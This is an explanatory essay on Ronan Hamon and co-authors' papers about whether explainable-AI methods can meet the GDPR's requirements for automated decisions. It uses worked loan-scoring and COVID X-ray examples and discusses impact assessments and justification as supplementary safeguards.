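# Ronan Hamon and co-authors on explaining automated decisions under the GDPR

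## What the GDPR asks of automated decisions, and the question the authors took up

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It restricts decisions about people that a computer makes without human involvement, and its preamble mentions a right to an explanation of such decisions. In two papers published in 2021 and 2022, Ronan Hamon and co-authors asked whether technical methods for explaining artificial intelligence can meet the law's requirements. They concluded that for complex models even the best available explanation may not be an adequate safeguard, and proposed combining it with a risk assessment of the system, a justification of its use and technical work on its robustness.

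*Impossible Explanations?* (Hamon et al., 2021) works from a single hypothetical case. A patient with COVID-19 symptoms arrives at a hospital during an outbreak. No doctor will be free for hours, but the patient can let an automated system decide from a chest X-ray whether an infection is likely. Ronan Hamon wrote the paper with Henrik Junklewitz, Gianclaudio Malgieri, Paul De Hert, Laurent Beslay and Ignacio Sánchez. It appears on pages 549 to 559 of the proceedings of FAccT 2021, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

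In *Bridging the gap between AI and explainability in the GDPR*, Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues (2022) kept the hospital case from the 2021 paper and added a bank that scores loan applicants. The second case matters because a reader of the 2021 paper could have attributed the whole difficulty to images, since an X-ray consists of thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually. A loan application is a table row with named entries, which makes a decision much easier to explain. They also went further into the law, asking what follows if a controller can explain a decision only in part or not at all, and what kind of regulation could make up for the gap.

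The paper appeared in a special issue of the *IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine* (volume 17, issue 1, pages 72 to 85), whose readers were mostly engineers. The guest editors, Alonso-Moral, Mencar and Ishibuchi (2022), report in *Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that they accepted five of 31 submissions. Hamon, Junklewitz, Sánchez and Beslay worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research body, while Malgieri and De Hert are data protection lawyers. Malgieri had already taken a side in the dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. De Hert wrote about the future of the key article with Guillermo Lazcoz in *Radical rewriting of Article 22 GDPR on machine decisions* (2021).

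### The legal texts

The GDPR gives rights to the data subject, the person whose data is processed, and places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process that data. Article 22 covers "Automated individual decision-making, including profiling". Its first paragraph gives the data subject the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

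Both conditions in that paragraph limit its scope. An advertisement for shoes, for example, has no significant effect on anyone, and a decision in which a human takes a real part is not solely automated. How much human involvement this requires was unclear from the start. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the national data protection authorities, said in its guidelines that token involvement does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

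Article 22(2) then lists three exceptions. A controller may take a solely automated decision if

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject,
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards of its own, or
- the data subject has explicitly consented.

Where the controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires suitable measures to protect the data subject, including "at least" three things: the right to obtain human intervention, the right to express a point of view and the right to contest the decision. The word "explanation" does not occur in the list. (Article 22(4) adds stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records, which bears on the hospital case.)

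Three other provisions, Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h), require the controller to tell people about any automated decision-making and, at least for the decisions Article 22 covers, to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The wording is the same in all three, but Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, Article 14 when the data come from elsewhere, and Article 15 whenever the person asks for access to their data.

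Much of this language is older than modern machine learning. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale recount in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) that European law had given people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automatic processing of their data since the 1990s. The law also included a forerunner of Article 22, which some member states read as a ban and others as a right to challenge a decision and bring in a human. The legislators kept wording that suited written rules and scorecards.

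Recital 71 repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". No other passage of the GDPR plainly provides for an explanation of an individual decision. Recitals are the numbered statements in an EU law's preamble that set out its reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties by themselves, so nobody can directly enforce the right in Recital 71.

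Article 35 also requires a controller to assess the risks to people's rights before high-risk processing. This data protection impact assessment (DPIA) plays a large part in what Hamon and co-authors proposed.

### Does a right to explanation exist?

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the argument in 2016 with a short paper whose title referred to a "right to explanation" in the new regulation. In their view, an adequate explanation would at least describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. Newspapers reported the idea, though Goodman and Flaxman devoted little of the paper to showing where the regulation contained this right.

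Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They first distinguished explanations of a system's functionality (its general logic, the categories of data it uses, its purpose and likely consequences) from explanations of a specific decision, which give the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result. They also separated explanations given before a decision (ex ante) from those given afterwards (ex post). A lender can tell an applicant in advance which kinds of data its scoring system considers and how the score will affect the interest rate, but it can tell her only afterwards which of her own data counted and with what weight.

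Wachter and colleagues denied that the GDPR grants any right to have a specific decision explained. The binding safeguards do not include such a right, and recital 71, which is not binding, cannot add it. An earlier draft of the law did include it, and the legislators appear to have removed it deliberately. The duties in Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision is made, so they can concern only the system's functionality, and Wachter and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring no more. They concluded that the GDPR grants only a "right to be informed". They added that even if a court did find a right to explanation, it would cover only the narrow class of decisions that are solely automated and significant.

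The regulators' guidelines gave them some support. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter and Mittelstadt, now writing with Chris Russell, pointed out that the Working Party described Article 15 as a duty to inform people about envisaged consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". The Working Party had general information in mind, such as the categories of data used, why they are relevant, and how the controller builds a profile.

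Selbst and Powles argued in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that the right comes from Articles 13 to 15, and that both earlier papers had looked for it in the wrong place. "Meaningful information about the logic involved", they said, is an explanation whatever one calls it. It is harder to say what "meaningful" requires. Because the articles give rights to the data subject, the information must be meaningful to her, and she presumably has no technical training. They proposed a functional test, under which an explanation is good enough if it lets her do something the law entitles her to do, such as contest the decision under Article 22(3) or work out whether she has a claim for discrimination. They wanted the test applied flexibly, without fixing in advance whether the explanation concerns the system or the decision.

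Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé took the same side that year in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, a title they worded as a reply to Wachter and colleagues, in nearly the same words. They used "legibility" to mean transparency and comprehensibility together. They read Articles 13 to 15 and Article 22 as one system, under which people should be able to understand both how an algorithm is built and how the controller uses it.

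According to *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a narrow right to an explanation may also follow from Article 22(3) itself. That paragraph obliges the controller to safeguard the data subject's "legitimate interests", and these include knowing the logic involved, which Articles 13 to 15 already guarantee. Edwards and Veale, by contrast, wrote that Article 22 contains no right to reasons and mainly lets a person stop the processing unless a human reviews the decision when the person challenges it.

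The drafting history is the sceptics' best argument, but its reach is limited. It counts against reading an explanation into Article 22(3) as a fourth item on the list, though the words "at least" leave the list open, and it does not settle how much "meaningful information" must contain. The distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision is also less firm than the sceptics needed. Wachter and colleagues conceded that if a controller uses a simple linear model and discloses it fully, a person can in principle predict the reasons for a specific decision in advance. The general logic of such a model already contains the individual explanation. This no longer holds when the model is complex, so the dispute about statutory wording also depends on computer science.

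Opinion has since moved towards those who say the right exists, though not everyone agrees. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) denies that the GDPR creates any general right to an explanation, while *A Procedural Sedative* holds that the GDPR and the later AI Act together provide one. Article 86 of the AI Act, a binding provision that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets beside the GDPR texts, entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems to "clear and meaningful explanations". Hamon and co-authors wrote before that article existed and before the EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR, in 2023, and the phrase about the logic involved, in 2025.

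### Where Hamon and co-authors stand

Hamon and colleagues note that the existence and form of a right to explanation are disputed, and that several member states have written one into national law. They assume, without trying to settle the dispute, that some explanation is due and that more is due when the risk is higher. They borrow a layered scheme from other scholars. In low-risk situations, a general account of how the algorithm works may be enough, which they derive from Articles 13 to 15. Medium-risk situations call for an explanation at the level of a group of similar people. High-risk situations may call for an explanation of the individual decision, for which they rely on recital 71.

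The top layer therefore rests on the least binding text, and the GDPR itself does not set out these layers. Hamon and co-authors accordingly say only that the controller in the hospital case "might" have to explain the decision reached. They also make an argument that does not depend on the recital. A human reviewer can supervise a decision effectively only if they can assess the processing behind it, and the regulators' guidelines accept that people can contest a decision, or express a view on it, only if they fully understand how and on what basis it was made. This partly answers Edwards and Veale, since a reviewer who doesn't know why the machine reached its result would struggle to correct it. Someone who rejects the right to explanation but takes the three listed safeguards seriously therefore still has reason to care whether explanation is possible.

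Lawyers had mostly not discussed whether the technology could meet the law's requirements. Selbst and Powles expressly set technical feasibility aside, remarking that if the law requires something a technology cannot provide, nobody can use that technology without changing or breaking the law. Hamon and co-authors start from the question of feasibility.

### The technical vocabulary

The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for making a model's workings or outputs understandable to people. Its terms overlap, and researchers often use them interchangeably. In Hamon and colleagues' usage, transparency means openness about the model's internals, such as its parameters, and about its whole development, including design choices, data and testing. Interpretability is a property of the model, the degree to which a human can follow it. Explainability is a broader notion that concerns the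 person receiving the explanation. A company could be transparent by publishing every parameter of a large neural network without anyone understanding its outputs.

A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, and a local one explains a single output. This closely matches the lawyers' distinction between explaining a system's functionality and explaining a specific decision.

Interpretable models are simple enough for people to understand directly. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so the weights show which way each input pushes the decision. A small decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow. For models too complex to read this way, developers use post-hoc methods, which are separate procedures that explain the output after the model is built. Three of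 these methods recur in the debate.

LIME explains a model's output for one case by approximating the model near that case with a simpler one. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the original model's output for each, and fits a small interpretable model, usually linear, to those results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original input. The simpler model's weights serve as the explanation.

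SHAP divides a prediction among the input features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. It takes the change in the output when a feature joins a set of others, and averages this over the possible sets. The contributions φ then satisfy

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

where f(x) is the prediction for this person and φ₀ the model's average prediction. If a bank's model puts the average risk of default at 10% and one applicant's at 30%, SHAP distributes the 20 points of difference over income, existing debts and so on.

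Saliency maps are used mainly for images. The simplest version computes how much a small change in each pixel would change the model's output and displays the result as a heat map over the picture. The map does not explain why a bright patch on a lung should count as a sign of infection, and researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet and society, doubt that such maps enable anyone to appeal a decision.

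A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change, without revealing the model's inner workings. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that they would have got the loan if their income had been €3,000 higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations with the GDPR in mind, and Hamon and co-authors tried them on the hospital case in 2021.

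## The argument that explanations of complex models may not be an adequate safeguard

Hamon and co-authors base their argument on two examples, a bank's loan decision and a hospital's diagnosis. They conclude that an applicant may not get an explanation suited to her situation even when the bank uses simple models, and that a generally legible explanation of the hospital's diagnosis may be impossible.

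### The loan applicant

In Hamon and co-authors' view, the legislators wrote the GDPR mostly with tables like the bank's in mind. One of the models they discuss is a logistic regression. An invented example shows how an applicant can read an explanation off such a model. Suppose a bank considers only income, in thousands of euros, and the number of missed payments:

log-odds of repayment = −2 + 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments

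The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default, so it is zero when the two are equally likely. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed one payment has log-odds of −2 + 2 − 0.8 = −0.8. Her probability of repayment is therefore 1/(1 + e^0.8), or about 31%, and a bank that lends only at 50% or above refuses her.

She can work out the reasons herself. One missed payment counts against her as much as having €16,000 less income (0.8 divided by 0.05). She would have reached exactly 50% and got the loan without the missed payment, or with an income of €56,000. If the missed payment is a clerical error, she knows what to contest. The explanation therefore passes the functional test that Selbst and Powles proposed. It also comes close to meeting the Working Party's guidelines, under which a lender that relies on a credit score should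 be able to explain the score and the rationale behind it.

The rationale is the weaker part, since the formula doesn't show why a missed payment should count for 0.8 rather than 0.4. Scoring models also may not stay this short. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, considers what would change if credit scoring came to rely on correlations among hundreds of interacting variables. Three hundred variables form 44,850 pairs. If the effect of a missed payment depends on many other details about the applicant, the bank can no longer tell applicants in general how much one would affect their score.

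### The patient

In a hospital case described by Hamon and colleagues, a nurse tells a patient that blood tests point to a possible infection. A doctor would normally decide to admit such a patient to intermediate care, because pneumonia can worsen quickly. In this case, the automated system has exceptional authorisation to make the diagnosis instead.

The system uses ResNet-50, a neural network with 50 layers and roughly 25 million parameters. Each layer transforms the output of earlier ones, and the last produces the probability that the patient is infected. On images it had not processed before, the system was right in 99% of cases and detected 85% of infections (its sensitivity).

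Hamon and co-authors hold that Article 22 covers this diagnosis because no human takes part in it and its effect on the patient is significant. The diagnosis affects the patient psychologically, and it can determine access to further care or lead to self-quarantine. They think the hospital could rely either on the patient's explicit consent or on a law authorising the system, and that it would then have to provide all the safeguards in Article 22(3).

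They are right that the diagnosis falls within Article 22, but the rest of the article is stricter and less uniform than they suggest. If the hospital relied on a law, that law, rather than Article 22(3), would have to provide the safeguards. An X-ray is also health data, and Article 22(4) forbids solely automated decisions based on such data unless the patient has explicitly consented or a proportionate law serves a substantial public interest. Hospitals usually process health data on the ground that they need it for diagnosis and treatment, which Article 22(4) does not accept. So unless such a law exists, the hospital needs the patient's explicit consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a patient who may deteriorate while waiting for a doctor would find it hard to refuse.

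Much depends on this article in medicine. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* points out that neither the traditional rights of patients nor the AI Act includes a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions.

### How much explanation each case calls for

The layered scheme that ties the detail of an explanation to the level of risk comes from Malgieri's earlier work with the American law professor Margot Kaminski. Kaminski and Malgieri (2019), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, argued that the debate over a right to explanation had become too narrow. They wanted controllers to use the impact assessment that Article 35 already requires to produce explanations at several levels. The abstract of the later version, *Multi layered Explanations from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in the GDPR*, describes explanation as a circular process rather than a static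 statement.

Credit scoring and medical diagnosis both count as high-risk, so under this scheme both may call for an explanation of the individual decision. The timing and audience can also vary. A bank might give an expert general information about its model before any decision, or justify a refusal to an applicant who contests it. For medical diagnosis, the 2021 paper's examples range from an advance description of the system to a counterfactual explanation of one patient's result.

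The scheme demands the most detail where the stakes are highest, and high stakes do not make a decision easier to explain.

### Complexity

Hamon and co-authors say machine learning is becoming more complex in its data, its models and the techniques used to build them. The data matter most to the person receiving the explanation. A patient told which pixels in a scan influenced a decision has nothing to dispute, whereas a loan applicant told about a missed payment can dispute it.

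The models have grown too. In 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* described networks that composed functions more than a thousand times and had more than ten million parameters. Wachter and colleagues doubted that explaining such internals would be of much practical use to data subjects, even if someone could do it, so they preferred counterfactuals.

Explanation methods add complexity of their own. Exact SHAP values quickly become unworkable to compute because n features form 2ⁿ sets to average over. Two features form four sets, and 20 form about a million. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard input size for ResNet-50, has 50,176 pixels, so nobody can compute exact values for each pixel. Developers instead use sampling or treat patches of the image as single features, but both methods give approximations, and the choice of patches affects the result. Tech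 Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* makes the general point that such approximations become less reliable as the model becomes more complex, and warns that they can create misplaced trust.

Hamon and co-authors add that XAI methods do not adapt to the recipient's technical background or allow a real exchange with them. This is the most dated part of their case, since they wrote it in 2022 and expected research to overcome some of these limits. A better interface could let a patient ask follow-up questions, but it would not by itself make the answers faithful to the network.

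### Accuracy and explainability

A second difficulty is that the most accurate models may also be the hardest to explain. People often treat this trade-off as a fact because large neural networks, and ensembles that pool the outputs of many smaller models, have produced many of the best-known advances in image and speech recognition.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favours interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, disputes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data like the bank's. Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the entries already have a meaning and someone has prepared the data carefully. If so, a bank can't justify an opaque model simply by citing accuracy and has to show what it gains from the opacity. The trade-off is more plausible for images. A logistic regression on thousands of separate pixels would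 be easy to write down but would probably diagnose poorly.

The hospital may also gain less accuracy from its network than one would expect from the 99% figure. If the network misses 15% of infections but errs in only 1% of all cases, at most about one test image in fifteen came from an infected patient (one in ten, if 99% is 98.5% rounded up). Suppose 300 of 10,000 people tested are infected. The network misses 45 of them and, since it makes 100 errors in all, wrongly flags 55 healthy people. A program that declared everyone healthy would be right 97% of the time, so in this example the network would add two percentage points of accuracy.

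If half of the 10,000 are infected instead and the error rates stay the same, the system misses 750 infections and wrongly flags about 28 healthy people, so its accuracy falls to about 92%. A negative result is then wrong about one time in eight, compared with about one in 215 when infections were rare. The patient in the hospital case has symptoms and a suggestive blood test and arrived during an outbreak, so one in eight is probably the better guide. A heat map of the patient's lungs doesn't show this error rate, although it bears directly on whether to wait for a doctor.

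### Correlation and causation

According to Hamon and co-authors, people often think a satisfactory explanation requires a causal link between the input data and the decision, and current AI systems are fundamentally limited in showing one. Taken literally, the claim about AI systems is too strong. A trained model is a function, and anyone with access to it can change an input and record how the output changes. In the invented credit formula, the link from the missed payment to the refusal is explicit.

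The formula does not explain cause and effect in the world outside it. The weight of −0.8 would reflect that earlier borrowers who missed payments defaulted more often. It does not show that missing a payment makes anyone default, and it applies equally to a borrower who ran out of money and one who was in hospital when the payment fell due.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni tested methods for detecting the disease from X-rays. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2021), they blacked out the centre of each image, which removed most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what remained. The results were similar to those for whole images, so the classifiers had evidently learned patterns in the data sets that had nothing to do with COVID-19.

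DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used XAI methods to find out what networks relied on to detect COVID-19 in radiographs. Saliency maps highlighted features outside the lungs, including the markers radiographers use to show left and right. They also used generative networks to make negative images resemble positive ones, and examined what had changed. They traced the problem to the training data, in which positive and negative images often came from different sources, so a network could score well by recognising the source. The systems appeared accurate but failed on images from new hospitals. The researchers warned that testing at other hospitals is not a complete remedy, because a shortcut may work there too.

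Neither study examined Hamon and co-authors' network, but they trained it by a published method and described its results as in line with published ones. The findings give some support to their doubts about causation, since a model can be highly accurate on its test images for medically irrelevant reasons. The findings also show that XAI can be useful, but it helped researchers who had the model, large collections of images and outside data for testing, whereas a patient has only a single heat map. A reviewing doctor is better placed than the patient, because the doctor can disregard a result if the map highlights a marker in the corner. The case against explanation is therefore stronger for the explanations a hospital owes the patient than for those it should give a human reviewer.

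### When the controller chooses the explanation

The discussion so far has assumed that the controller is trying to explain its decision honestly. Sebastian Bordt and co-authors drop that assumption in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They argue that in most situations where people request an explanation, the party giving it and the party receiving it have opposing interests. Post-hoc explanations are so ambiguous in practice that the provider can choose one that suits its interests. They conclude that these methods are unsuitable for achieving the law's transparency aims, which other mechanisms can often achieve better.

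The credit formula is enough to show the ambiguity. SHAP explains a score by comparing the applicant with a reference group. For a formula of this kind, each entry's contribution to the log-odds is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. The example below uses invented averages and the same applicant as before, with an income of €40,000 and one missed payment.

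| Reference group | Average income | Average missed payments | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | €44,000 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Successful applicants | €64,000 | 0.25 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

The missed payment was the main reason for her refusal when she is compared with all applicants, but her income was the main reason when she is compared with successful applicants. Both calculations are correct. A bank that feared a dispute over its payment records could choose the comparison with successful applicants, and she could not tell that it had made a choice. The bank could publish the weights of a formula this short, but with a complex model she has to depend on the method the bank picked.

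Even honest controllers face a limit that follows from a mathematical theorem. People want an explanation to point towards a change that would reverse the decision, and they want nearly identical applicants to get nearly identical explanations. No method that assigns a weight to each feature can guarantee both for every model. For example, a lender might refuse loans between €10,000 and €20,000 and grant smaller and larger ones, while applicants can change their request by up to €5,000. Someone asking for €12,000 should hear that a smaller amount would help, and someone asking for €18,000 that a larger one would. If the weight on the loan amount changes smoothly from negative to positive between them, it must be zero for some applicant in the middle, who would be told that the amount is irrelevant even though it alone determines the decision.

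Bordt and co-authors' objection applies more strongly to the bank than to the hospital. A hospital and its patient both want a correct diagnosis, at least until something goes wrong and the hospital has to defend itself. The loan decision is technically much easier to explain than the X-ray diagnosis, but the applicant has more reason to distrust the explanation. This extends Hamon and co-authors' doubts to a case where complexity is not the main obstacle.

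### What people can do with an explanation

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it. Hamon and co-authors borrow the term "transparency fallacy" for this risk. The explanation may be too technical, or the person may lack the attention, interest or mental capacity to understand it. This lack may be temporary, as with a feverish patient in an emergency ward.

The term comes from Edwards and Veale, who used it for an illusion of remedy. They thought that individual rights place an unreasonable burden on the average data subject, and that giving people meaningful information about an algorithm's logic was more feasible than many assumed. Their objection therefore does not depend on the model being complex, and applies even to the two-variable credit formula if the applicant does not know what a logarithm is. It is a reason not to rely on explanation alone, whatever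 model the controller uses.

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) tested how legal experts respond to explanations of a credit decision. They recruited academics and professionals working on AI and law and showed them several XAI explanations of decisions by a model too complex to read directly. These included SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which compare the applicant with similar cases that had a different outcome. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews, then sorted the answers into categories they developed from the material.

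The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not name any method that complied with the GDPR. The experts tended to judge an explanation by whether it would let people exercise their rights, much as Selbst and Powles had proposed. They also said that the bank and the applicant might want different things from an explanation.

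The views of nine hand-picked experts cannot show what lawyers in general think, and no loan applicants took part. The study also started from the premise that Article 22 requires decisions to be understandable to some extent, so it is not evidence that the right to an explanation exists. It is still informative about the bank example, which was supposed to be the easy case. If specialists in AI and law struggle with SHAP values for a table of financial data, most applicants will probably do no better.

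Hamon and co-authors conclude cautiously that in some cases the best available explanation "might not" count as adequate under Article 22(3). A strict reading would then leave what they call an impossible choice between a law that prohibits advanced systems because nobody can explain them and regulators who tolerate systems that formally breach the GDPR's transparency duties. Prohibition would be less drastic for the bank, which could go back to a simpler model and might lose little accuracy. The hospital has no such substitute, and its patient would have to wait several hours for a doctor.

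## The proposal: impact assessment, justification and trustworthiness-by-design

Hamon and colleagues do not want to ban systems that nobody can explain, or to have regulators overlook breaches of the transparency duties. The ban would be narrower than their wording suggests. Contributors to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, point out that the GDPR prohibits only fully automated decisions, so a system that prepares a decision for a human may still be lawful. On a strict reading, the hospital could not let its network diagnose patients alone, but a doctor could consult it. An article in Tech Policy Press makes a case for accepting such limits, on the grounds that a right to explanation is workable only with interpretable models and that there are other reasons to restrict automated decisions.

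Hamon and colleagues propose a third way, a "non-monolithic" interpretation of the right to explanation. Explanation would be one safeguard among several, and a controller whose best technical explanation is unsatisfactory would have to add others. They find support in several parts of the GDPR. Article 22(3) and recital 71 offer a varied set of tools, in which they include contestation, human involvement and auditing of the algorithm. Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved" without saying that this must be a full explanation. Article 5 adds general principles, such as fairness and accuracy, that bind every controller.

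The point about Articles 13 to 15 is the most solid, and even Selbst and Powles, who defend the right to explanation, wanted a flexible test. The point about Article 22(3) proves less, because its safeguards are cumulative. A bank that offers human review must still let the applicant contest the decision, and nothing in the article lets it offer more of one to make up for less of the other. (Recital 71 doesn't mention auditing by name either, though it does call for appropriate statistical procedures and for measures against errors and discrimination.)

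The GDPR's fines are another reason not to treat the tools as interchangeable. A controller that withholds the information due under Articles 13 to 15 risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for failing to carry out an impact assessment is half that. The regulation therefore supports adding safeguards where an explanation is weak, but gives much less support for accepting a weak explanation because the other safeguards are good.

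### The impact assessment

The first safeguard Hamon and colleagues would add is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that Article 35 requires before high-risk processing. They list ten signs of high risk and attribute them to the European Data Protection Board, the successor to the Working Party. The Working Party's draft of April 2017 had ten signs, but the final guidelines of October 2017, which the Board later endorsed, have nine because the Working Party removed data transfers outside the EU from the list.

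The slip doesn't affect either case, since neither depends on such transfers. Under the final guidelines, processing that meets two criteria usually requires a DPIA. The bank meets at least three because it scores people, makes automated decisions that significantly affect them, and can keep them from getting a contract. The hospital meets at least four because it makes automated decisions, uses health data, deals with vulnerable people, and applies a new technology.

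Both controllers must therefore carry out a DPIA, however well they can explain their decisions. The proposal adds a new use for the DPIA, which is to make up for what the explanation lacks. The controller would disclose meaningful information about the assessment and preferably publish at least part of the report. In the table below, the risks and nearly all the remedies come from Hamon and colleagues, while the entries for the first two steps illustrate what Article 35 would require.

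| Step | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the processing | Which records the model uses, and how a score leads to a refusal | Where the training X-rays came from, and what follows from each result |
| Assess necessity and proportionality | Whether a simpler model or fewer data would do as well | Whether the shortage of doctors justifies a diagnosis without one |
| Analyse the risks | Discrimination; unsustainable interest rates for people in financial trouble or with a gambling addiction; hardship for families | Discrimination in access to treatment; missed infections that harm patients and their contacts; false alarms that cause distress and use up scarce drugs |
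| Seek people's views | Ask representatives of borrowers | Send questionnaires to patients who used the system |
| Reduce the risks | Check the training data for bias; review the effects of decisions regularly | Check the training data for bias; track errors by group; run simulations; send patients from groups at risk to a human |

Controllers with opaque models can do all of this without looking inside them. Suppose the hospital later tests everyone and finds 1,000 infected patients, 900 from the majority population and 100 from a minority. The network detected 792 infections in the majority and 58 in the minority, for a total of 850, which matches the 85% sensitivity the hospital expected. But an audit that measured each group separately would show that the network missed 12% of infections in the majority and 42% in the minority, even if nobody could explain a single diagnosis.

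Such an audit is harder for the bank because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas the hospital can find out later who was infected. The bank can compare refusal rates between groups, and default rates among borrowers, but neither comparison shows directly how many good borrowers it turned away. Checking the training data has the same weakness if the data cover only past borrowers.

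Checking for discrimination also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Article 9 generally forbids controllers to process special categories of data, such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, and a bank has no ordinary reason to hold them. Hamon and colleagues acknowledge this criticism in a footnote and refer to a reply elsewhere. The difficulty seems manageable for an audit. The bank could ask a sample of applicants for explicit consent and keep their answers away from the people and programs that make decisions. The AI Act also now permits some use of such data to detect bias.

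The difficulty is greater when the remedy is to send groups at risk to a human, because the hospital would need to know every patient's group at the moment of diagnosis. Patients from the minority would also have to wait hours for a doctor while others got an immediate result. If the doctor really decides, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the patient loses the safeguards of Article 22. That loss is less troubling when the doctor examines the patient and can give reasons and change the outcome, which is what the safeguards are for, and the rest of the GDPR still applies. It would be troubling if the doctor merely signed off on the network's result and the hospital then treated the case as outside Article 22.

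### What the refused applicant would learn

Langenbucher observes in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust* that a person whose credit score is lower than expected will probably want to know why, either to change their behaviour or to prepare litigation. A DPIA serves neither purpose well. An applicant might learn from it that the bank's model treats women and men alike, but not that she was refused the loan because of a missed payment. An audit of thousands of decisions would also be unlikely to reveal a clerical error in her payment record.

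She might not see the assessment. The GDPR does not generally require controllers to publish a DPIA, and the official guidelines only encourage them to consider releasing a summary. Even the data protection authority receives a DPIA only if it asks for one, or if the controller must consult it because a high risk remains after mitigation. Hamon and colleagues write that Article 35(9) requires controllers to seek the views of data subjects' representatives, but the duty applies only "where appropriate" and gives way to commercial interests and the security of the processing.

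One reply is Kaminski and Malgieri's layered scheme, in which the controller uses its work on the DPIA to produce explanations for individuals. This works better for the hospital than for the bank. In the invented example, the hospital could tell a patient from the minority that the network misses 42% of infections in people like her. That would probably help her decide whether to wait for a doctor more than a heat map of her lungs would. The loan applicant needs to know about her own file, and statistics about people like her are a poor substitute. A DPIA therefore makes up for a missing explanation better when the person mainly needs to know how far to trust a result than when she needs to dispute the facts behind it.

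### Justifying the system

The next part of the proposal is a justification test based on the principles in Article 5. An explanation describes how a system reached its result, whereas a justification gives reasons to think that the system is lawful and fair and that the controller should be using it. Even a perfectly clear model can lack a justification. The credit formula in the previous section, for example, contains no reason for the weight it gives a missed payment. To justify the formula, the bank would have to show that its lending records support that weight, that missed payments are not a proxy for something like ethnicity, and that it deletes old records when it no longer needs them.

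Malgieri (2021), in *"Just" Algorithms*, set out the legal basis for such a test. The controller would issue a justification statement, possibly derived from the DPIA, proving that its system is not unfair, discriminatory, obscure or unlawful in practice. Malgieri argues that the GDPR already requires this. Article 5 contains the principles, Article 22 presupposes that people can meaningfully contest decisions, and Article 35 requires the controller to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.

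The GDPR firmly supports placing the burden of proof on the controller. As *Fairness and Accountability for AI* sets out, Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with the principles and for being able to demonstrate that it does, and Article 24 requires it to adopt measures for that purpose. Neither article requires the controller to demonstrate this to the data subject, so a general duty to give her a justification statement goes further than the text. Malgieri's link to contestation is the better argument for such a duty, since an applicant can hardly challenge the fairness of a model if only the bank knows the justification for it.

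Justification cannot simply replace explanation, because transparency is itself one of the principles in Article 5. Malgieri includes it, but Hamon and colleagues leave it out when introducing the principles that might supplement an explanation, although they name fairness, lawfulness, accuracy and several others. A hospital that applied the full test would have to account for its network's opacity under the transparency principle, and satisfying the other principles would not remove the problem. The hospital could reply that transparency covers more than the reasons for each decision, and that it had been open about its data, tests and error rates. That reading is reasonable, but it again raises the question of how much explanation is enough.

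Hamon and colleagues also suggest that high performance in a critical application, where it could save lives, might justify the risk of losing human legibility. In law, performance alone cannot justify this, because accuracy is not among the exceptions in Article 22(2). Under the official guidance, companies should find simple ways to convey the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2018), it follows that a controller must know its own criteria, and to this extent its algorithm may not be a black box. The hospital knows that its network analyses X-rays, but not which features of an X-ray affect the output.

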